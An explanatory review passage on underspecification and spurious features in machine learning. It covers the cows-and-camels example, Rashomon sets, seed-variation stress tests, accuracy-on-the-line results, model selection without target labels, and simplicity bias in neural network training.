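# Out-of-distribution generalisation under underspecification and spurious features in vision and question-answering benchmarks

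## What does it mean for training data to underspecify a task?

Machine-learning classifiers learn from labelled data, inputs such as photographs that people have paired with the answers they want. Training usually works by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which adjusts a model's internal numbers to make its average error on the training examples as low as possible. Often many models reach about the same low error by relying on different features of the input, and they give different answers when the data change. Researchers call this underspecification.

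*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) defines underspecification as a property of a pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification more plainly as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those their pipeline enforces.

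The usual safeguard is held-out validation. In the standard workflow described in *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), a practitioner splits the data at random into training and validation sets, chooses a type of model, runs ERM on the training set, and uses validation scores to refine the design by trial and error. This catches memorisation, since a model that has merely stored its training examples will do badly on new ones. But because the split is random, both sets come from the same distribution, so validation measures performance on in-distribution (ID) data and not on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which is drawn from a different distribution. A change from one distribution to the other is called a distribution shift.

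Models usually fail under a shift because some feature of the input stops being informative. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift. Because this definition depends on what we expect in the future, we cannot tell from a single dataset alone whether a feature is spurious.

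### Cows, camels and four rules

The stock example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the ground they stand on. It has a real precedent in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, where Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but "cow" was missing from its top five labels for two pictures of cows at the seaside. Their main experiment used images from automatic wildlife cameras at fixed spots in the American Southwest. A classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at locations it had trained on and 41.04% wrong at new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate at new locations was still more than double, so the scenery around the animal probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

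Suppose an idealised training set contains 500 images of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. Under this complete correlation, the spurious feature (background) predicts every label, and no training example favours the intended feature (the animal's shape). An animal rule (answer by the animal's shape) and a background rule (answer "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand) both score 100% on the training set.

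A balanced test set has 250 images of each combination: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, and camels on sand. The animal rule still scores 100% on this set. The background rule scores 50%, because it classifies the 500 images with familiar pairings correctly and the 500 with unfamiliar pairings incorrectly. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and background where it performs worst, is 0%.

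Two more rules fit the training set just as well. A strict rule labels an image "cow" only if it shows a cow shape on grass, while a lenient rule does so if it shows a cow shape or grass. The two yes-or-no features have four combinations, two of which are absent from training. There are exactly four ways to label the missing combinations, and the training labels don't determine which is correct.

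| Rule | Training score, complete correlation | Training score, 95% correlation | Balanced test, average | Balanced test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Background | 100% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Strict (cow and grass) | 100% | 97.5% | 75% | 0% |
| Lenient (cow or grass) | 100% | 97.5% | 75% | 0% |

In the 95% correlation column, 25 of the 500 cows stand on sand and 25 of the camels on grass. This lowers the spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the background rule agrees with the true labels, from 100% to 95%. The background rule's test scores are as bad as before, but its training score is now five points below the animal rule's, so ERM's training objective now favours the animal rule.

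It is less certain that training will lead the network to use the animal. A large network could use the background for 950 images and memorise the other 50, which would give 100% accuracy in training and about 95% in validation. The table also assumes that the network can recognise the animal perfectly. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) sets up a formal cows-and-camels problem in which the animal signal is a hundred times fainter than the background signal, so a linear model needs large weights to classify by the animal alone. Ordinary training also tends to favour simple features such as grass over more complex ones such as the shape of a cow.

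### The set of good-enough models

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) formalise this ambiguity in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Given a class of models F and a data distribution p, the ε-optimal set contains every model f in F whose expected loss L(f) on p is at most ε, for some small tolerance ε. If the loss is the error rate, all four cow rules belong to the set under complete correlation, even at ε = 0. At 95% correlation, the strict and lenient rules enter the set once ε reaches 0.025, and the background rule enters at 0.05. A few exceptions to the correlation therefore shrink the set, by an amount that depends on ε.

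Models in this set make almost the same predictions on the training distribution. When two classifiers disagree on an input, at least one is wrong, so two models that each err on at most ε of in-distribution inputs can disagree on at most 2ε of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that source data alone do not give enough reason to prefer one model in the set over another.

A closely related idea in statistics is the Rashomon set. Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the set as all models whose training loss is within θ of the best model's. This threshold is relative to the best model, whereas Lee's is absolute. On a noisy task whose best possible error is 25%, an ε-optimal set with small ε is therefore empty, while a Rashomon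 set always contains at least the best model. The 2ε argument also fails on such a task, because two models that are each wrong a quarter of the time may disagree on half of all inputs.

The size of a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much its models disagree, which limits its use as a measure of underspecification. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets than varying the order of the data, yet the models in those smaller sets disagreed more in their predictions. When networks agreed on an answer, larger sets did not reliably show more variation in which input features the networks relied on.

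Teney and colleagues treat the Rashomon effect as almost a synonym for underspecification, but it compares models only on ID data, so their own definition adds a condition on OOD predictions. The definition uses a dataset with training and validation parts, a class of models H, and the set of natural inputs. H′ is the largest subset of H in which every model has training and validation risk below small constants, and any two models give different OOD predictions with probability close to 1. The degree of underspecification is the ratio of volumes, vol(H′)/vol(H). Semenova and colleagues had already proposed a similar Rashomon ratio, the volume of the accurate models over the volume of all models, which does not require the models to disagree.

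The definition covers only natural inputs. An image classifier accepts any grid of coloured pixels, and nearly all such grids look like television static. Photographs occupy a small part of that space, and the literature calls that part the data manifold. Two classifiers could agree on every photograph anyone will ever take and still differ wildly on static. Teney and colleagues point out that if such differences counted, virtually every conceivable model would be severely underspecified and the definition would be pointless. The degree of underspecification therefore depends on which inputs people expect to meet. If a classifier will only be used on a farm that will never have camels or a beach, the cow data may specify the task well enough.

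Taken literally, though, the definition is too strict. With only two possible answers, three models cannot all disagree on the same image, so H′ could contain at most two distinct functions, and a pair of functions normally has zero volume. Even the animal and background rules differ on only half of the balanced test set. The ratio is better read as a description of what matters (good fit, plus different behaviour on natural OOD inputs) than as a number to compute. In practice, Teney and colleagues look at how many models they can train that fit the data but rely on different features.

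### Why more of the same data does not help

If animal and background are perfectly correlated, a sample of any size has zero probability of containing a cow on sand. A rule that classifies by animal and a rule that classifies by background then give the same answer on every image that can be drawn, so their losses are equal on every possible training and validation set. Someone who starts out thinking the animal rule is ten times likelier than the background rule will still think so after seeing any number of images. If the correlation is 95%, a random sample of 100 images has a more than 99% chance of including at least one exception, on which the rules disagree.

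*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The training data don't rule out a network that swaps its answers when that pixel is yellow. The paper connects this problem to Nelson Goodman's 1946 puzzle about "grue" emeralds, which are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald anyone has seen supports both descriptions, "green" and "grue". The guarantees of classical learning theory don't apply here because they assume that training and test data share a distribution.

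One of their theorems shows how the guarantee weakens as the training and test distributions diverge. The weight ratio ρ is the smallest ratio of training frequency to test frequency among all events that are reasonably common in the test data. The number of examples that suffices for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/ρ, provided the true rule is in the model class and the learned model fits every training example. In the 95% version of the cow problem, cows on sand make up 2.5% of training images and 25% of the balanced test, so ρ is 0.1 and about ten times as much data suffices as when the distributions match. Under complete correlation, ρ is 0 and the theorem gives no sufficient sample size.

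More of the same training data cannot determine which rule is right. The most direct help is a label from the new distribution. Lee and colleagues note that a single labelled image of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between the animal rule and the background rule. The lenient rule, which accepts either cue, also calls that image a cow, so excluding it requires a labelled image of a camel on grass as well. Unlabelled pictures of cows on sand would show that the rules disagree, but not which one is right.

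Data from several sources can also help resolve the underspecification, if the source of each example is recorded. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of cow pictures show green pasture and another where 90% do. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which suggests that a model should not rely on it. Shuffling the two collections together, as is routine, hides this variation. The method works only if the spurious link differs between sources, so adding more countries where every cow stands on grass would not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in a linear model that if the spurious features behave alike in every environment, the stable ones can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data, and that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

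When the sources do differ, how much the remedy helps depends on assumptions. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two auxiliary environments can be enough if every source of noise in the underlying causal system shifts between environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple setting in which Arjovsky's method selects a predictor that generalises worse. Zhou and colleagues add that finding the stable features may be computationally infeasible even when the data identify them, though that result depends on an unproved hardness assumption.

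Counterfactual examples can also help, such as an image of the same pasture with the cow replaced by a camel. Or a person can supply the missing knowledge directly. Lee and colleagues suggest looking at heat maps of the image regions that drive each model's answer and keeping the model whose maps highlight the animal. This requires someone who knows that the label depends on the animal, and such knowledge does not carry over from task to task. Teney and colleagues observe that preferring colour or texture to shape, a mistake with cows, would be sensible for traffic signs.

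A general principle such as Occam's razor would spare people that work, and Aaronson and colleagues propose sparsity, a preference for rules that depend on few features. Sparsity rules out the yellow-pixel network, the rule in Goodman's emerald example, and the strict and lenient cow rules, since each uses a second feature unnecessarily. But the background rule and the animal rule each use one feature, so sparsity doesn't favour either. Their transfer guarantee doesn't apply either, because it requires training and test data to have the same joint distribution over all the features that the true rule and the learned rule use, and in the cow problem that distribution shifts.

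### When the best model is the wrong one

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older kind of failure, a structural mismatch between the training problem and the deployment problem. In an underspecified pipeline, an acceptable model exists among the near-optimal ones, but whether training returns it can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. Under a structural mismatch, the model that scores best on in-distribution data is itself unsuitable for deployment.

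Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits, is a clear case of structural mismatch. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule based on the digit can beat 75% accuracy. They then coloured the images so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. Colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did, so the failure did not come from picking the wrong one of two equally accurate rules. A network given greyscale versions of the images scored 73.0% in the test.

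The distinction between underspecification and structural mismatch matters when trying to fix the problem by training many models and choosing among them. This search can succeed on an underspecified task, because the intended rule fits the data as well as its rivals do. On Colored MNIST, where the mismatch is structural, the search would have to accept models that fit the training data more than ten points worse than the best one, and many other models would also qualify at that tolerance. Classifying cows and camels can be either kind of task. If the background is completely correlated with the animal and the pictures are clear, the task is underspecified. If the correlation is 95% and the pictures are so poor that the animal is recognisable only 92% of the time, the mismatch is structural, because the background predicts the label better in-distribution than the animal does.

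## Can ordinary test scores show which model will generalise?

People who train several candidate models usually keep the one with the best held-out score. When the data underspecify the task, those scores are nearly tied, so the choice is close to arbitrary. How much this matters depends on how far the tied models differ after a distribution shift, which D'Amour and colleagues devised a simple protocol to measure.

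Researchers retrain one pipeline many times, changing only something that should not matter. This is usually the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. They confirm that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out accuracy, then run them all on the same stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary validation does not cover.

For image classification they used ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common baseline network, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on another image collection. One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet pictures, here at the highest intensity. The other, ObjectNet, contains crowdsourced photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard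 deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Under pixelation, the ResNet-50 scores spread more than twenty times as widely as on ImageNet. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on any corruption. It was slightly more informative on ObjectNet. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order. The correlation here was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT, and only the BiT figure was clearly above zero. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet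 images from the same classes.

The variation between models matters more here than the drop in accuracy. Under a structural mismatch, models trained identically except for the random seed should all fail in much the same way. If they fail to different degrees, the training data did not fully determine their behaviour, which then depended on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether the variation could be due to chance. If errors on ObjectNet were distributed at random among the ResNet-50 copies, a spread as wide as the one they observed would be very unlikely (p = 0.002), whereas the spread on ImageNet was consistent with chance (p = 0.203).

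Still, the seeds explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, and the best copies lose nearly as much as the worst. Some of that shared loss may be structural, and some surely occurs because a heavily pixelated photograph contains less information. But part of it could be underspecification that the protocol can't detect. If 50 networks trained on images of cows and camels all learned to classify by the background, they would all fail alike, even though the data also permit classifying by the animal. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed explores only some of the near-optimal models.

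The same protocol can measure reliance on a known shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. Test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between each model's gender associations for professions and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They also found signs of underspecification in models for retinal and skin images.

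### Accuracy on the line

In other experiments, held-out accuracy looks like an excellent guide to OOD accuracy. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy. They rescaled both axes with the probit transform, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

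The fit was tightest where the new data closely resembled the old. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later attempt to reproduce it. Across 1,060 models, a line explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images from later years. For wildlife cameras at new locations, it was 88.1% among pretrained models and 53.6% among models trained from scratch. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but the drop was predictable. Longer training, more data from the same source or different training settings generally moved a model along the line rather than off it.

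These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues, whose 50 ResNet-50 copies had almost identical ID accuracies. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ID accuracies differed widely. A line fitted across a wide range indicates that a model with 90% ID accuracy will probably beat one with 70% out of distribution, but it is little help in choosing between two models tied at 75.9%. The line is therefore far more reliable for replacing an old classifier with a much better one than for choosing between seeds.

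Miller and colleagues also offer a small theory of why the line appears. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in some direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. If Δ is random and independent of the classifier, then any linear classifier satisfies the following bound with probability at least 1 − δ, where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform:

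|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever the classifier relies on, so the right-hand side is small and the accuracies lie near a line of slope α/γ. The slope in the paper's simulation is 0.7, so an ID accuracy of 95% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%.

Spurious features violate the independence assumption. In the cow problem, the shift changes only the background, so it lowers the accuracy of classifiers that rely on the background without affecting those that rely on the animal. Miller and colleagues note that the linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. Photos from a farm by the sea could have the same effect on cow classifiers without an adversary.

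They also found exceptions in practice. When they added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variance, but this rose to 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital.

### When better scores mean worse generalisation

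*Predicting is not Understanding* argued that ID and OOD performance are not necessarily linked. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later reported cases where one rises as the other falls, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained only the last layer of ten copies of a network pretrained on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all copies, extra passes raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

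The pattern was clearer in a second group of models, which Teney and colleagues trained with a penalty that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. In this group, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. When they replotted the ordinary models, keeping only those with ten passes and pooling all ten copies, the inverse trend disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical line, with equal ID accuracy and varied OOD accuracy. Florian Wenzel and colleagues had also found such a line in an earlier large study, which reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The relationship researchers find can therefore depend on which models they plot.

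Teney and colleagues also tried five other datasets, using standard training methods and no diversity penalty, and found inverse correlations of varying strength between ID and OOD accuracy on four. One was Waterbirds, which contains bird pictures whose land or water backgrounds act as the shortcut. Stopping training on Waterbirds at the highest ID accuracy gave a different model from stopping at the highest OOD accuracy.

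Their explanation is misspecification, which the previous section called structural mismatch. They prove for linear regression that adding a spurious feature can lower a model's ID error while raising its OOD error, if the feature's link to the label changes enough. Colored MNIST is an extreme case. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

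We do not yet know how often this happens, and Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate. An inverse trend within one family of models also does not mean that every model faces the same trade-off on that dataset. On Camelyon17, other methods that build in knowledge of the task exceeded both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

### Do the benchmarks test for spurious features?

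Miller's evidence covers many datasets, but perhaps few in which a shortcut fails. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited show accuracy on the line. By their reasoning, success on those datasets is poor evidence that a model avoids shortcuts. Their reasoning would also explain why ordinary ERM often scores best on them.

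A strong linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is a reason to doubt that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, but the lack of one doesn't show that it does. For example, Gaussian noise weakens the relationship on CIFAR-10 without reversing any link between a background and a label. Whether the criticism matters also depends on what the benchmark is for. Someone who wants to predict how well a satellite classifier will do next year can use Miller's line, whether or not the data contain a harmful shortcut.

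A strong correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can also hide failures on part of the data. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, searches these examples for a subset of a chosen size on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. It gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.

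On chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation between models' ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images. On 55,000 of those images (77%), selected with OODSelect, the correlation was −0.60, so the positive overall correlation must come from the other 23%. At one location in the wildlife-camera data of Beery and colleagues, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 images (16%).

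A search for negative correlations might find them by chance, so the team ran several checks. They chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets of images kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero, so the chosen images were not simply the hardest. When the two groups of models shared no architecture families, the effect on chest X-rays was weaker but still present. The search also found far fewer such images in some datasets. In PACS, where models train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches, it found only 250 of 3,929 images that together gave a correlation of −0.3.

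These checks make a chance result unlikely, but they don't identify the shortcut. The selected X-rays differed from the rest in several ways, including patients' sex and race and the presence of support devices, but this doesn't establish that the models used any of these differences. The effect may also depend on how the models were trained. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets, ID accuracy was positively correlated with accuracy on the selected images (0.62 to 1.00). They don't take this as evidence of robustness, because these public datasets may already have been in the models' training data, or both sets of images may be equally unlike that data.

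### What else can a selector use?

If held-out accuracy can't identify the right model, researchers need another way to choose it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. It compares nine training algorithms on seven datasets under three selection rules, and finds that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art throughout.

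The most direct substitute for ordinary test scores is a labelled validation set from a different distribution, but it helps only if its shift resembles the one the model will encounter. D'Amour and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 copy that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on others, so a model chosen for its accuracy on pixelated images may be no better on blurred ones. For this reason, Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions.

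A few labels from the target distribution may be enough to choose between models, depending on how much the candidates differ. On the balanced cow test, seven random labels are more than 99% likely to settle the choice between the animal and background rules. But if two models on a two-class task score 82% and 80% and disagree on a fifth of the images, it takes about 2,000 random labels for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Labelling only the images where the models disagree, much as Lee and colleagues do, would cut this to about 400.

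Unlabelled target data can also help. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out that Miller's line helps to rank models but doesn't give their OOD accuracy without labelled OOD data. Their method is one of several that estimate OOD accuracy from unlabelled samples. These methods still need samples from the target distribution, which a developer may not have before deployment.

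Inspecting the features, for instance with heat maps, needs no target data, but it is much harder with X-rays than with photographs of cows. Salaudeen and colleagues note that AI systems can predict a patient's race from X-rays using cues that people have not yet been able to see. The same team tried to automate the inspection by having AI models describe how the images chosen by OODSelect differed from the rest, but the results were unreliable. For example, the models suggested "x-ray or radiographic" as a description for VLCS, a collection of everyday object photographs.

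Many papers avoid the problem by reporting oracle selection, which means they score every model on the labelled test set and publish the best result. This assumes a perfect selector, which nobody has in deployment. But it does show whether a method produced any good model at all, which is useful because selecting by ID accuracy could discard that model before anyone measured it. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark study that first tuned every method for ID accuracy, so that all of them scored 98–99%, and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance. With so little variation in ID accuracy, the study had almost no chance of finding one.

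An oracle score also rises with the number of models, even if the method adds nothing. The 50 ResNet-50 copies averaged 19.7% on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of the 50 should reach about 25%, a gain of more than five points from changing seeds and using the test labels to pick the best model. For a fair comparison, the ERM baseline therefore needs as many models as the diverse method, and the same oracle.

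### Predicting failure from training data alone

Three papers from 2026 look for warning signs in the trained model or the training process, without using OOD data at prediction time. Such methods can work only if the shifts that occur in practice tend to make the same kinds of model fail, because a score computed only from a model and its training data doesn't depend on where the model is used. For example, if one cow classifier is deployed at a beach and an identical one at a site where the background really does determine the label, both get the same score, although the right model is different for each site.

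Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, look for signs of poor generalisation in a network's internal features. Just before its final layer, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The images of one class form a cloud of points, and the paper uses two measures of these clouds. Effective dimension reflects how many directions a cloud spreads in, with more weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart. Effective utility runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 0 when the clouds collapse to single points. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, lower values of both went with worse performance on new classes, even when ID accuracy was similar. The researchers suggest that an over-compressed network has kept too few features beyond those its original task required.

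They then examined 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch provides two sets of ImageNet weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights always have the higher ID accuracy. To measure transfer, they froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features for each of nine other datasets. The geometric measures predicted the better set of weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The paper reports 37% for ID accuracy, which corresponds to 67 of all 180 comparisons.

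In this comparison, choosing by ID accuracy means choosing v2 every time. A tougher baseline is to choose v1 every time, which the paper's results show would have been right in 85 of the same 126 cases, or 67%. Choosing by geometry differed from this rule for only one architecture, WideResNet-50, where it was right on eight of nine datasets. The test also concerns new classes, which require labels and a newly trained classifier, rather than familiar classes with a shortcut that no longer works. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same and corrupted the images, ID accuracy was the best predictor. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) also uses geometry to pick robust checkpoints (saved versions of a model) without target data. It builds graphs of neighbouring training examples within each class.

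Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tries to anticipate when a model will fail because a shortcut no longer works. The task is again to separate low digits from high ones, but this time a coloured pixel in the top-left corner reveals every training label, and the OOD images lack the pixel. In many training runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rises together at first, then a gap opens. Monin trained a logistic regression to predict whether a lasting gap of more than five points would begin within the next 200 training steps. Its inputs summarise nine quantities over the last 100 steps, including the loss, the network's confidence and the size of its weight changes.

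On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, where guessing scores 50%, the predictor was right 74% of the time on held-out runs and 71–72% on two independent batches. Accuracy fell to 61–63% when the inputs included only the current values and not the recent history. In runs where no gap ever appeared, the full predictor raised false alarms in about 3% of the windows it examined, compared with 75–82% for the version that used only current values.

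Monin needed OOD accuracy to label the training runs and to exclude those in which the gap opened too early, although the predictor never receives it as an input. The predictor therefore learned from networks that had already failed on the same shortcut. It was right 58% of the time when applied without retraining to a different type of network on the same digits. A version that used only confidence and entropy (a measure of how uncertain the network's predictions are) kept more of its predictive power.

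## Why does training settle on simple features, and how can gradient penalties make models use others?

The animal rule and the background rule fit the cow images equally well, so any explanation of why a network learns the background rule has to involve how networks train. Most networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on a small random batch of examples. Researchers had proposed that SGD is biased towards simple models, and that this simplicity bias is why large networks do well on new in-distribution data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined "simple" precisely and found that the same bias can also do harm.

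### Counting the pieces of a boundary

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature. For example, a feature might be a single number that always lies between −1 and −0.1 for one class and between 0.1 and 1 for the other. A single cut at zero separates the classes, so this feature is as simple as possible. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate along the number line. With three slabs, one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides, so separating them takes two cuts. Five slabs take four cuts, and seven take six.

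The main synthetic dataset used by Shah and colleagues has 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, each of which predicts every label. To find out which features a trained network relied on, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature left the networks guessing, but they still separated the classes perfectly when all 49 slab features were shuffled at once. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were learnable. Networks still relied on the linear feature when slab features outnumbered it by 249 to one.

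The same thing happened with images. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a photograph of a car or a truck below, and the digit always corresponded to the vehicle. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, even though GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

The team also proved a theorem about networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and d − 2 features of pure noise. After a number of training steps that doesn't grow with d, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √d, and the slab weights have barely moved from their random starting values. This is probably because the two features have different class averages. The linear feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, so a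 small change to its weight can immediately lower the error. The three-slab feature averages zero in both classes, so at the start a small change to its weight in either direction makes almost no difference.

The bias towards simple features can persist even when they are less predictive than complex ones, so it can be more than a tie-break between equally predictive features. In another experiment, the linear feature could predict only 95% of labels, while each of 49 seven-slab features predicted all of them. Shah and colleagues trained six sizes of network with 180 combinations of settings each, and kept the combination with the best validation accuracy. The chosen networks scored 98–99.9% in training and 94–95% on test data, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the linear feature was shuffled. They had used the simple feature and memorised the exceptions, as seemed possible in the cow example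 at 95% correlation. A network that used the slabs would have scored 100% in validation and been chosen, but the search never produced one.

It is less clear how far this carries over to photographs, because nobody can count the linear pieces needed to recognise grass. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The bias harms out-of-distribution generalisation only if spurious features tend to be the simpler ones, as Shah and colleagues hypothesise. Their hypothesis is plausible for cows on grass, and it probably becomes more plausible as tasks get harder, because a harder task leaves room for more shortcuts that are simpler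 than the task itself.

### Why retraining and regularisers don't help

Retraining with a different seed does not solve the problem on these datasets, and neither do most other routine changes. Shah and colleagues tried three optimisers, four activation functions, and initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. They also tried two common regularisers meant to prevent overfitting: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and L2 regularisation, which keeps the weights small. The networks still used only the simplest feature.

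A network that already relied on the slabs still used them after further training on data that included the linear feature, but it used them less and began using the linear feature too. When the team averaged the network's starting weights with random ones, training removed its reliance on the slabs entirely.

Ordinary ensembles, which average the predictions of independently trained networks, help when different seeds lead the networks to use different features. This happened when every feature had five slabs. With few training examples, each network reached about 75% accuracy, and ensembles of five and ten improved on this by about 15% and 20%. But when the data had one noisy linear feature that allowed at most 75% accuracy, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten stayed at 75%. This may also reconcile Shah's results with those of D'Amour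 and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 copies varied so much under pixelation. A new seed can change which of several equally simple features a network uses, but it seems unlikely to make the network pass over a simple feature for a complex one.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, had a similar limit. It made networks combine more of the simple features but left the complex ones unused.

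*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) tested further regularisers on collages of four small images, each of which predicts the label. The regularisers were dropout on the pixels, penalties on the size of the input gradient, and spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores. With 32 networks per setting, the best accuracy on any image other than the handwritten digit was at or barely above chance. Each regulariser pushes every model in the same direction, towards smoother functions or smaller outputs. If the digit also offers the smoothest solution, that push does not favour using the other images.

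### Penalising aligned gradients

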